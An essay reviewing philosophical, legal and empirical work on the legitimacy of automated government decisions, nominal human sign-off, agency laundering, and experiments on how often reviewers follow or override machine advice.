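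Defenders of the performance view can reply, as the philosopher Richard Arneson does, that democracy is itself justified by its results. The dispute therefore extends beyond machines. It is about whether Keller has a complaint if a system treats her correctly but she had no say in its use. The democratic side seems stronger here, partly for a reason that does not depend on equality. Before anyone can call one system better than another, somebody has to decide how bad a wrongful suspension is compared with a missed overpayment, and accuracy figures cannot settle that question.

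### Who holds the power, and who can check

Lazar's own view is that power should be judged by what it is used for, how its holders exercise it and who they are. Keller's agency might have a good purpose and still fail on the second point by applying unpublished rules, or on the third by letting a supplier set policy. Success on one point does not cancel failure on another, although Lazar accepts that a sufficiently important purpose can make power permissible overall despite such a failure.

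The secretly appointed litter constables failed what Lazar calls a publicity requirement, which Lazar supports by comparing authorisation with consent. People have hardly consented if they don't know what they are agreeing to, and citizens have hardly authorised an agency if they cannot find out what it does. Citizens must also be able to withdraw their authorisation, so they need to know what they have authorised and whether it still stands.

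The agency therefore owes an explanation to the whole political community as well as to Keller. Even if it treated her correctly and she has no complaint, other citizens could still object to how it reached the decision. In some ways this makes the duty easier to meet. The agency does not have to send everyone an account of every decision, and it can give sensitive details to elected representatives in private, as armed forces do. It does not have to explain a model's inner workings either, but it should be able to show which rules and evidence the system used, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people made the choices behind it.

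Some critics say that this holds machines to a higher standard than clerks, whose real motives are often obscure. Lazar replies that the required explanations concern procedures and evidence, which an office can record without knowing anyone's motives. A harder objection is that an opaque system might govern well. Lazar compares a community that relies on such a system to a person who follows a horoscope in every decision and, by luck, prospers. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why.

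Together, Lazar's two papers create a problem for anyone who wants to give a machine the right to decide. If people control the system effectively, those people hold the power and need authorisation. If nobody controls it, the system may hold the power, but citizens cannot easily supervise it or take the power back. One possible solution is to treat the machine like a central bank, which makes its own decisions although parliament can change its mandate or abolish it. That would work only if parliament could actually manage without the machine.

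### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt test decision systems against three standard theories of state legitimacy and find that consent is a poor standard for them. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, but people often don't know that a system has assessed them, and many could not follow an explanation of how it works. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so under a consent standard they would be the most likely to face illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent works at best for services that people can reasonably do without.

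Under public reason, a theory associated with John Rawls, the legitimacy of power depends on whether it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable citizen would reject. Officials should defend those essentials with reasons that citizens can share despite their different religions and philosophies. Reuben Binns has proposed a similar constraint for algorithmic decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that shared reasons do not settle all the questions designers face. Nearly everyone agrees that benefits should go to the people entitled to them, but that does not determine how many people like Keller an agency may wrongly suspend to catch one fraud. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, and for groups with many values in common, such as some professions.

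Stone and Mittelstadt are "cautiously optimistic" about democratic authorisation, which aims to give citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Legislatures and regulators could set limits on decision systems and leave technical choices to experts. Parliament already does this with insurers, which can set premiums but must hold capital and must not discriminate. Citizens never have fully equal influence in practice, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat this kind of legitimacy as a matter of degree.

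Technical choices are hard to separate from political ones. A statute that requires only "accurate and fair" systems would still let the supplier set the threshold for suspending Keller, which is the problem Stone and Mittelstadt set out to solve. New Zealand's general power to automate raises a similar doubt, because Parliament granted it without knowing which decisions the ministry would automate or how. Such authorisation gives the ministry some democratic backing, but less than a vote on a particular system and its error rates would.

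### Agencies that give up their judgment

Calo and Citron start from the fact that the U.S. Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, yet agencies write binding rules, enforce them and decide disputes about them. Courts have accepted this largely because modern government needs more expertise and flexibility than a few hundred legislators can supply. For similar reasons, courts long deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024).

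Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up the qualities that justified its power when it hands its judgment to software it does not understand. Congress could buy the software itself, and "a Congress of machines has no need for a middle person," they write. Their evidence comes mainly from lawsuits. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care, and officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. In Texas, a court called a system for rating teachers a "house of cards". Calo and Citron don't see the same problem with human contractors, who can still know the subject, give reasons and adapt.

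Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits probably bring out the worst cases, and that most of their cases involve state agencies, although the constitutional argument concerns federal ones. Officials could become experts in the systems they run, but Calo and Citron are sceptical after two decades of failures. They do not want to abolish agencies or ban the technology, and they blame much of the automation on tight budgets. They think agencies should adopt a tool when it strengthens the expertise and flexibility that justify the agencies' power. One of their examples is software that helped a North Carolina police force identify officers at risk of misconduct.

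Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise never gave anyone a right to decide. If so, it is hard to see how losing expertise could take that right away. The argument they object to is stronger as a claim about the terms on which Congress delegated power. If Congress chose an agency for its judgment, the agency acts outside those terms when it stops using that judgment. This version would not apply to routine steps such as New Zealand's automatic renewals for carers, but it would apply to a decision about whether Keller deliberately hid income.

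Calo and Citron wrote about systems that could not respond to unusual circumstances. A language model can read Keller's letter about her sister's loan and take it into account, so inflexibility is now a somewhat weaker objection. But the official who has to defend the result may understand the system no better than before.

### Whether good design can strengthen an agency

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that careful adoption of AI can increase an agency's legitimacy. They deny that AI is either merely a tool or a moral agent. Like Engin and colleagues, they hold that responsibility requires someone others can punish. A developer can make software respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response or delete the software's memory. An agency that treats software as responsible therefore creates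 an "ethics sink", where responsibility seems to have passed to someone but has disappeared.

Schmitz and Bryson compare AI instead to the rules, hierarchies and records that already shape what officials do. An official may cite a procedure to justify an action, and nobody thinks the procedure is to blame. Their framework has three requirements:

- People remain accountable for every decision that AI affects, and the lines of accountability are clear and just.
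- People can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- The agency adopts AI only where this does not weaken its legitimacy or its stewardship, meaning its ability to provide long-term stability.

Under these conditions, they argue, AI could make an agency's work easier to inspect, for example by keeping fuller records. Their argument is about what good design makes possible, and it does not show that agencies usually achieve it.

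The second requirement is probably the hardest. Schmitz and Bryson's example is a program that marks where two documents disagree, and a person can check its output by reading both. A clerk can likewise check whether Keller received certain deposits. But if the software ranks claims, checking those at the top does not reveal whom it wrongly left out. Schmitz and Bryson say that people can always evaluate such systems if laws and decisions remain readable, but a readable decision may still be very hard to verify.

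Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, take nearly the opposite position. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", even when people use them as intended. They argue that officials who pass their work to machines lose skills and stop teaching them to colleagues. Automation also hides the rules and removes the moments when someone might have objected. As people deal more with machines and less with one another, institutions lose the solidarity they need to adapt. In one case they imagine, the tax authority demands $100,000 from someone and can only say that its AI system is assumed to be free of bias and error.

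Both pairs value officials who disagree. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm. Schmitz and Bryson worry that AI will reduce the variety of moral outlooks among officials, and that a hostile government could quickly repurpose an automated bureaucracy for its own ends. Schmitz and Bryson think agencies can design against these dangers, while Hartzog and Silbey think the damage is inevitable.

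Hartzog and Silbey's claim of inevitability is hard to defend, because a single institution that used AI heavily and remained skilled and accountable would count against it. Some of their evidence is also indirect, such as a survey in which workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. They also rely partly on claims about what AI cannot do, such as produce truly original ideas, that have become less plausible. But the outcome they describe may still be the usual one, even if it is not inevitable. They expect financial pressure to push institutions into replacing staff, and Calo and Citron found that agencies often automated to save money. An agency that buys software to cut staff is unlikely to keep enough experienced people to check what the software does.

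### How far the arguments reach firms

Several of these arguments are much weaker if Keller's bank acts on the system's output. The limits on what Congress may delegate do not bind a bank, which may use any lawful tool. Raz's account is about directives, and a bank that cancels an overdraft is not telling Keller what to do. The account fits employers better, because software that sets shifts and targets gives workers instructions.

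Calo and Citron's argument hardly applies to the bank, whose right to lend comes from owning the money. It might apply to professionals licensed by the state for their skill, such as a doctor who signs whatever a program proposes. Schmitz and Bryson's demand for verification makes sense in any office, but the accountability they describe runs to elected officials, while a bank answers to its owners. Hartzog and Silbey's argument applies most widely, because it covers hospitals, universities and newspapers, whoever owns them.

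For Lazar, the answer depends on whether a firm governs, that is, sets and enforces rules other people live by. Online platforms do this when they enforce copyright, and since the law can make them liable for what they leave up, they tend to remove too much. Users' acceptance of the terms does not make this power legitimate, because staying offline means giving up too much to be a reasonable alternative, and people who share their data also reveal things about others who never agreed.

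In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar gives the example of contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google and Apple built a system for phones that protected privacy but could not support health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar objects that the choice belonged to public health authorities, even if the companies struck the right balance. Keller's bank does not govern in this sense when it cancels one overdraft. A credit bureau whose score nearly every bank follows comes much closer, because its formula affects who in the country can borrow.

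## When does a human signature disguise a machine's judgment?

The clerk's approval in Keller's file would look the same whether the clerk had spent an hour on Keller's bank records or had clicked through two hundred files before lunch. Keller cannot tell from her letter which happened, and a minister who asked to see the file might not be able to tell either. People who defend decision systems as mere tools assume that officials still make the decisions, but the approval alone does not show that an official made this one.

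### Real and apparent involvement

Most writing on "humans in the loop" is about whether a person takes part in a decision. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, also ask whether a person appears to take part. They consider a human to be in the loop when a machine first sorts the cases and a person then has some real influence over particular ones, for example by overriding a result or moving a case up the queue. Programmers who built the system do not count. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

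| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a counter clerk announces a result that the clerk cannot change |
| **No human appears to be** | Faux automation: hired workers type up receipts for an app that supposedly scans them | Full automation: a lottery picks the winners |

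Appearance matches reality under both manifest humanity and full automation, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think either can be the right choice. They would accept full automation for routine, low-stakes enforcement and for lotteries, where nobody should judge who deserves to win.

Faux automation hides the people doing work that users attribute to software. Customers of the expenses app Expensify were dismayed to learn that strangers had been reading their receipts. Faux automation also leads users to blame the wrong cause. A Facebook user may blame "the algorithm" for removing a post when a tired human reviewer removed it by mistake. More automation might even prevent such mistakes.

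A skeuomorph is a design feature copied from an older version of a thing, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a person can be this kind of ornament. Their example is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who turns a driver away for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. Because the clerk is human, the driver supposes that a good argument might work, but the clerk has no power to make exceptions.

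Brennan-Marquez and colleagues trace two kinds of harm to this false appearance. The driver loses any real chance to contest the decision, because seeing a human involved calms people down without offering them a remedy. The public is harmed too, because voters can hardly decide whether they want a type of decision automated if they believe officials still make it. A minister could truthfully tell parliament that officers approve every suspension, and parliament might then never debate the software.

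Having a person deliver a machine's decision also has benefits. Many people think a person should tell a patient that the illness is fatal, even if that person had no part in the prognosis. But this benefit doesn't seem to require deception, because a doctor can deliver a machine's prognosis kindly and still say where it came from.

Keller's case is harder to detect than the driver's. The driver at least hears that no exceptions are possible, whereas Keller never meets the clerk, who has the legal power to refuse a suspension. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that their table leaves out such matters of degree, and that people may know a human is involved but misjudge the role. Keller would be right that a person approved her suspension and wrong only about what the approval involved.

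### When approval is only nominal

A sign-off is nominal if the person giving it lacks the time, information, power or incentive to decide otherwise. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automatic except that a person rubber-stamps the results.

One of Wagner's examples is border policing, where software analyses passenger records and social media data to pick out travellers who might be smugglers or terrorists, and an officer then decides whether to search them. Officers can ignore the software in theory, but Wagner thinks they almost never do, partly because the police also use each search to test the software, so skipping one would spoil the test. The evidence for this is thin. It is largely conversations with people who know the systems, plus a figure from the EU's border agency that guards have 12 seconds on average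 to judge a traveller, which is not about this software. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could also operate in a benefits office that judges its clerks by how many files they close.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

- **Time:** the reviewer has little of it for each case.
- **Qualification:** the reviewer is poorly qualified for the task.
- **Liability:** the reviewer bears heavy legal liability if something goes wrong, which suggests that the organisation wants somebody to blame.
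- **Support:** the reviewer gets little help with work that is stressful or needs long concentration.
- **Adaptation:** the reviewer has to adapt to the system, when it should be the other way round.
- **Information:** the reviewer cannot see everything relevant to the case.
- **Agency:** the reviewer lacks authority to change the result, or very rarely does so.

The clerk with ninety seconds per file and no access to Keller's bank records fails the criteria for time and information, and full authority to refuse would not make up for that. Wagner gives no thresholds, so an office that does well on some criteria and badly on others is hard to classify.

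The same reviewer may also assess one case properly and approve the next in name only. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this in recruitment. Its *meaningful human involvement* describes how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, then reject a low-scoring candidate with a click. Low-scoring candidates may therefore miss out on human review when they need it most.

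*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and treats them as a failure of the organisation more than of the reviewer. On this view, oversight depends on whether the institution can still slow, challenge and stop the system. A conscientious clerk might notice that the software is misreading statements from one bank. If the clerk can only correct files one at a time, the software will keep making the same mistake in other people's files.

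### Agency laundering

A weak review does not by itself mean that anybody is dodging responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, describe what more it takes. Agency laundering is escaping responsibility for a decision by presenting it as the work of some other person, process or machine. ("Agency" here means the capacity to act, not a government office.)

Their introductory example involves no computers. The head of a university department wants to abolish an unpopular subject and has the power to do so, but would rather avoid the anger of those who teach it. The head therefore gives the decision to a committee, having picked members who want the subject gone. When the teachers protest, the head says that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues draw five conditions from the case:

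1. Someone is morally responsible for a matter.
2. They make sure that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in it.
3. They state or imply that this other party has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far they caused the result themselves.
5. They therefore fail to account properly for something they are responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose the head expects the same result from any committee, but appoints one because they believe departments should govern themselves. The head then owes an explanation only for appointing the committee, and can give it.

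Keller's welfare agency meets the first two conditions, since it is responsible for suspensions and has brought in both the software and the clerk. It meets the third if it tells the public that a trained officer reviews every case. It meets the fourth if that statement hides its managers' decision to allow ninety seconds per file, and the fifth if Keller asks why her money stopped and learns only that an officer approved it. Rubel and colleagues note that a human in the loop can be used for laundering just as well as a machine can. An agency with both can point to the software when someone alleges prejudice, and to the clerk when someone objects to being judged by a computer. Keller's agency could avoid the charge of laundering by publishing and defending the suspension threshold and the time allowed per file, even if the review remained poor.

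The software company set the threshold, so it has to answer for that choice, and whether it has done so depends on what it told the agency. If it designed the product expecting clerks to approve nearly everything, but says it only makes recommendations, it is probably laundering. If it told the agency how often the system errs and how long a proper check takes, and the agency cut the time anyway, the company has answered for its part.

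The clerk could also launder, by saying "the computer flagged it" despite having had the time and the records to check. But Rubel and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only if they had access to the relevant facts. A clerk who could not see the bank records does not meet that condition, and is better described as the means by which the agency launders.

Rubel and colleagues apply their conditions to two American cases. Houston's school district used software scores to dismiss teachers as ineffective, and defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Pupils' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, so the defence misdirected anyone who asked for reasons. Rubel and colleagues call this laundering. They conclude that the Wisconsin courts did not do the same in the *Loomis* case, where a judge saw a defendant's COMPAS risk score before sentencing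 him. The judge gave other reasons for the sentence, and the state's supreme court ruled that such scores must not determine a sentence and need independent support.

This second verdict is less certain. Rubel and colleagues concede that the judge may have been finding reasons for a conclusion that the score had already suggested. In that case the stated reasons hid the machine's influence, and a rule requiring such reasons would make the disguise more convincing. An agency that required its clerks to type a justification for each approval would have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. The latter also recommends written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Both measures take time, and agencies often buy software to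 save time.

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder without meaning to. Managers who have never tested their clerks' reviews may sincerely believe that the reviews work.

### Who takes the blame

When a system fails, the person whose name is on the decision is easy to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator for what an automated system did, even when the operator had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

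In 1979 the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted after operators shut off emergency pumps. The operators had made mistakes, and newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows why Elish thinks the idea covers more than scapegoating. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Under its certification, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure. Similarly, when office software officially only recommends, the clerk officially makes every decision, and every wrongful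 suspension counts as the clerk's mistake.

Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, which cannot show how common the pattern is. One counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and investigators had months to trace it before the story broke. Elish expects crumple zones mainly right after highly publicised accidents. Wrongful suspensions get little publicity, so a clerk may be safe from blame until a scandal breaks.

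People may blame a human for a machine's failure even when they know the machine was in control. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, everyone knew the car had been driving itself. The local police chief still said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking had been switched off.

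A signature can also disguise a machine's judgment when no person is blamed for it. Suppose Keller's agency admits that her suspension was wrong, repays her and disciplines nobody, but keeps sending letters that imply an officer decided. The public is still as misinformed as before, even though the clerk has suffered nothing.

Since the two effects are separate, a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If letters stated that software had proposed the decision and named the clerk who approved it, the disguise would be gone but the clerk would be easier to blame. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that failures lead to reviews of the whole system and not to scapegoating. Wagner points to an EU aviation rule that protects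 staff from punishment for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, unless they were grossly negligent. A similar rule would protect the clerk, but Keller would still not know that software had proposed the decision.

### Why agreement proves nothing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, suggest asking what effect any human in the loop has and what evidence shows it. The obvious evidence is the override rate, the share of a machine's proposals that human reviewers change. Wagner's last criterion treats very rare overrides as a sign that the reviewer has no real say. The next section reports the rates that researchers have measured, but arithmetic shows why no override rate is enough on its own to establish a reviewer's effect.

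Suppose that every case has two possible outcomes, suspend or continue, and that one of them is correct. The machine errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly reverses a share *w* of its correct results. Then:

- override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*
- error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Each of the two offices handles 10,000 cases. In the first, the machine errs in 10% of cases, and the reviewer catches 20% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct results. In the second, the machine errs in 1% of cases, and the reviewer catches 95% of the errors and wrongly reverses 0.1% of the correct results.

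| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 200 | 95 |
| Correct results the reviewer wrongly reverses | 90 | about 10 |
| Outcomes changed | 290 (2.9%) | about 105 (1.05%) |
| Agreement with the machine | 97.1% | about 99% |
| Errors after review | 890 (8.9%) | about 15 (0.15%) |

Review in the first office changes only 2.9% of outcomes and lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.9%. Yet all 10,000 files record a human decision, including 800 in which the reviewer approved a machine error. The second office's reviewer removes about 85% of the errors but agrees with the machine more often, so anyone who compared only the agreement rates would mistake that reviewer for the rubber stamp.

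Two reviewers with the same machine and the same override rate can produce very different error rates. A reviewer in the first office who reversed 290 cases and was right every time would reduce the error rate to 7.1%. If the reviewer instead chose the 290 cases at random, about 29 reversals would correct errors and 261 would overturn correct results, raising the error rate to 12.3%. Adding a person can therefore make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

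Statistics that correct agreement for chance do not solve the problem. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) notes that the best known of them, Cohen's kappa, can be low despite high agreement when most cases pass review.

To measure *c*, an agency has to give reviewers errors it already knows about. It could put 100 wrong proposals among the clerk's ordinary files and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk catches 20, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%, an imprecise estimate but far below 95%. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. It also recommends tracking error detection alongside override frequency, and sometimes testing staff without the system's help. The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information.

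*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That holds over the long run, but a clerk who sees 50 files a month from a machine that errs in 1% of cases will have no errors to override in about six months out of ten.

Planted errors measure only *c*. To estimate *w*, the agency also needs files it knows to be correct, and thousands of them if wrongful reversals are as rare as one in a thousand. The planted errors must also resemble the machine's real mistakes, which Wagner says differ from human mistakes and are hard for people to predict. A clerk who spots a misspelled name may still miss a family loan the software has counted as income. Errors found by investigating a random sample of past cases would probably be the best ones to plant. Someone must also remove the planted suspensions before a real claimant loses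 money.

Reviewers' own opinions are a poor measure of how well they are doing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident even though they missed defects that produced no visible failure. They missed them because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would have exposed the fault.

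### Officials have always signed other people's work

Ministers sign letters that civil servants drafted, and senior officials approve recommendations on files they have barely read. If nobody calls these signatures a disguise, it may seem unfair to object when a machine writes the draft.

Officials have long signed decisions they did not fully understand. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes more than a century in which American courts and legislators struggled to understand the expert agencies they oversaw. Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, in a case about emissions rules, that he sided with the agency when he was confused. Caputo separates two questions outsiders may have about a decision, why it was made and who is responsible for it. A minister's signature has mostly shown who is responsible, and few people who receive a minister's letter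 imagine that the minister studied their file.

When a minister signs a letter without reading it, however, a civil servant has normally studied it. That person can explain the recommendation, refuse to make one, and face discipline for a careless one. If Keller's clerk approves the software's proposal unread, no human being has considered her case. The old practice worked tolerably well because someone lower down had already made the judgment, which is the part the machine takes over.

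Supervisors also know roughly where their juniors go wrong, often because they have done the same job. That experience is less useful with software if Wagner is right about the errors software makes. Junior officials tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a program with a badly chosen threshold makes the same mistake in every office that uses it.

Software has some advantages over a human official. An agency can run Keller's file through the software again with one deposit removed and see whether the proposal changes, which it cannot reliably do with a person who remembers the file. It can also test the software on thousands of known cases. Caputo argues that AI could make government easier to understand by helping courts and the public to question records too large for them to read. Like a junior official, software can warn that a case is doubtful. It can attach a confidence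 score, and a language model can write out reasons for doubt, but these warnings help only if the clerk has time to read them.

The objection is right that a signature can mean "I answer for how this office judges cases" rather than "I have judged this case". An official could then honestly sign for a machine's decisions without reading each one, but only if the official had the power to inspect the system, change its threshold and switch it off. Keller's clerk has none of these powers, so the clerk can honestly vouch only for a review of her file.

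## How often do human reviewers change what the machine proposes?

Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in a hundred of the categories that software assigned to unemployed people. In a European experiment, hiring and banking professionals went against a machine's clearest advice almost half the time. As the two imaginary offices in the last section illustrated, an override rate alone cannot show whether reviewers do any good. To interpret these figures, it helps to know what the reviewers could see, how long they had, and what effort or risk disagreeing involved.

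### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for an online experiment. Half worked in human resources and half in banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

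The applicants were 528 members of the public. A few months earlier, they had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and had then decided how much of a loan to repay, though they didn't have to repay any of it. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, or if the person they lent to had repaid more.

About a third of the participants chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two AI groups which kind of system they had, and warned the last group that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

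The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, but published accounts differ on how often that was. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early news article, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The team's conference abstract, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, reported that they followed it in 55% of cases. A later article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stressed only that people were "just as likely to follow" either system.

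The full report explains all three. The two applicants in a pair could be up to two grades apart. When the gap was two grades, the professionals picked the better-graded applicant about 55% of the time. The 55% therefore applies to the strongest advice, and it is close to the 50% expected from someone who ignored the grades and tossed a coin. "Just as likely" is also correct, but it compares the two systems, and a reader could easily take it to mean that people obeyed both.

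Even so, the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians. A small effect on each decision can add up when the same system advises on many of them. If it raises one applicant's chance from 50% to 55% in each of 10,000 such choices, about 500 jobs or loans go to a different person.

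The professionals gained nothing by using their own judgment. Bankers with the generic system picked people who repaid 110 points on average, against 109 for bankers with no system, which is about what random picks would have produced. Following every recommendation would have brought in 120. (That figure may flatter the machine, because the applicants were the same people whose results the researchers had used to train it.)

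In a conference paper on the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from machines. But the professionals may have been reluctant to take advice from anyone, and the experiment cannot quite rule that out, because nobody received the same grades from a human expert. The professionals had to pick one of two people, with neither as the default, whereas Ruth Keller's clerk sees a single proposal and a button marked "approve".

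### People who followed biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, got nearly the opposite result. They recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom gave usable answers, and asked them to shortlist candidates for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five résumés. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unsuitable, included to catch participants who were not paying attention.

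Participants first chose candidates without advice. They then chose with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers had simulated these recommendations to look like an AI system's. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often the White candidates were in the majority.

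| Advice | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

For high-status jobs, about 90% of participants followed the system when it was severely biased in either direction. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices matched the system's almost exactly. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it. When it severely favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of White candidates than they had been without advice.

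It is easy to read too much into the 90% figure. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject a recommendation and could use it to break a tie. They earned a flat fee, and most had little or no experience of hiring. The researchers also excluded the 15% of trials in which someone picked the unsuitable candidate, and some of those trials went against the system's advice, because it never recommended that candidate. The experiment shows that people with almost no racial preference of their own, at least for high-status jobs, can quickly adopt the preference in a machine's recommendations, but it doesn't show that a recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate because software recommended someone else.

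Some participants took an implicit association test before they saw the résumés. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often. This is limited evidence for bias training. Task order had a statistically significant effect overall in combination with job status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect also did not depend on which advice people saw, so the test may have changed their view of the candidates without making them more sceptical of the machine.

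### Automation bias and selective adherence

People may follow a machine's advice for different reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the advice even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice that fits one's prejudices and discount advice that does not. A clerk with automation bias would suspend anyone the software flagged, while a selective clerk might suspend Keller but give the benefit of the doubt to a flagged claimant with a more familiar surname.

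*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias.

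The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Officials may instead differ from other people in this respect, or the effect may be less reliable than it appeared in the second experiment.

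The finding on automation bias is also limited, because people may trust an algorithm no more than an expert and still trust both too much. If the clerk approves a bad proposal from the machine, it makes little difference to Keller whether the clerk would have approved it as readily from a colleague.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Explaining a recommendation did not change how much they trusted it. Officers who rely on their own judgment in this way may catch the software's mistakes, but may also dismiss a correct recommendation that challenges a prejudice.

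An agency that watches only its total override rate would miss selective adherence. Suppose a clerk overrides 10% of proposed suspensions. If the files are split equally between two ethnic groups, the clerk could be overriding 18% for one group and 2% for the other. The agency would have to break down the overrides by group to see this, and then check whether the difference arose because the software had made more mistakes about the first group.

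### Advice from language models

Most of these experiments used scores, grades or bare recommendations. A language model can also generate reasons and cite evidence, which might make its advice easier to check or just more persuasive.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles. If a person sued by a debt collector does not respond, the collector can ask the court for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so the court's own check is often a defendant's only protection. Staff must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages, and they spend about four minutes on each case.

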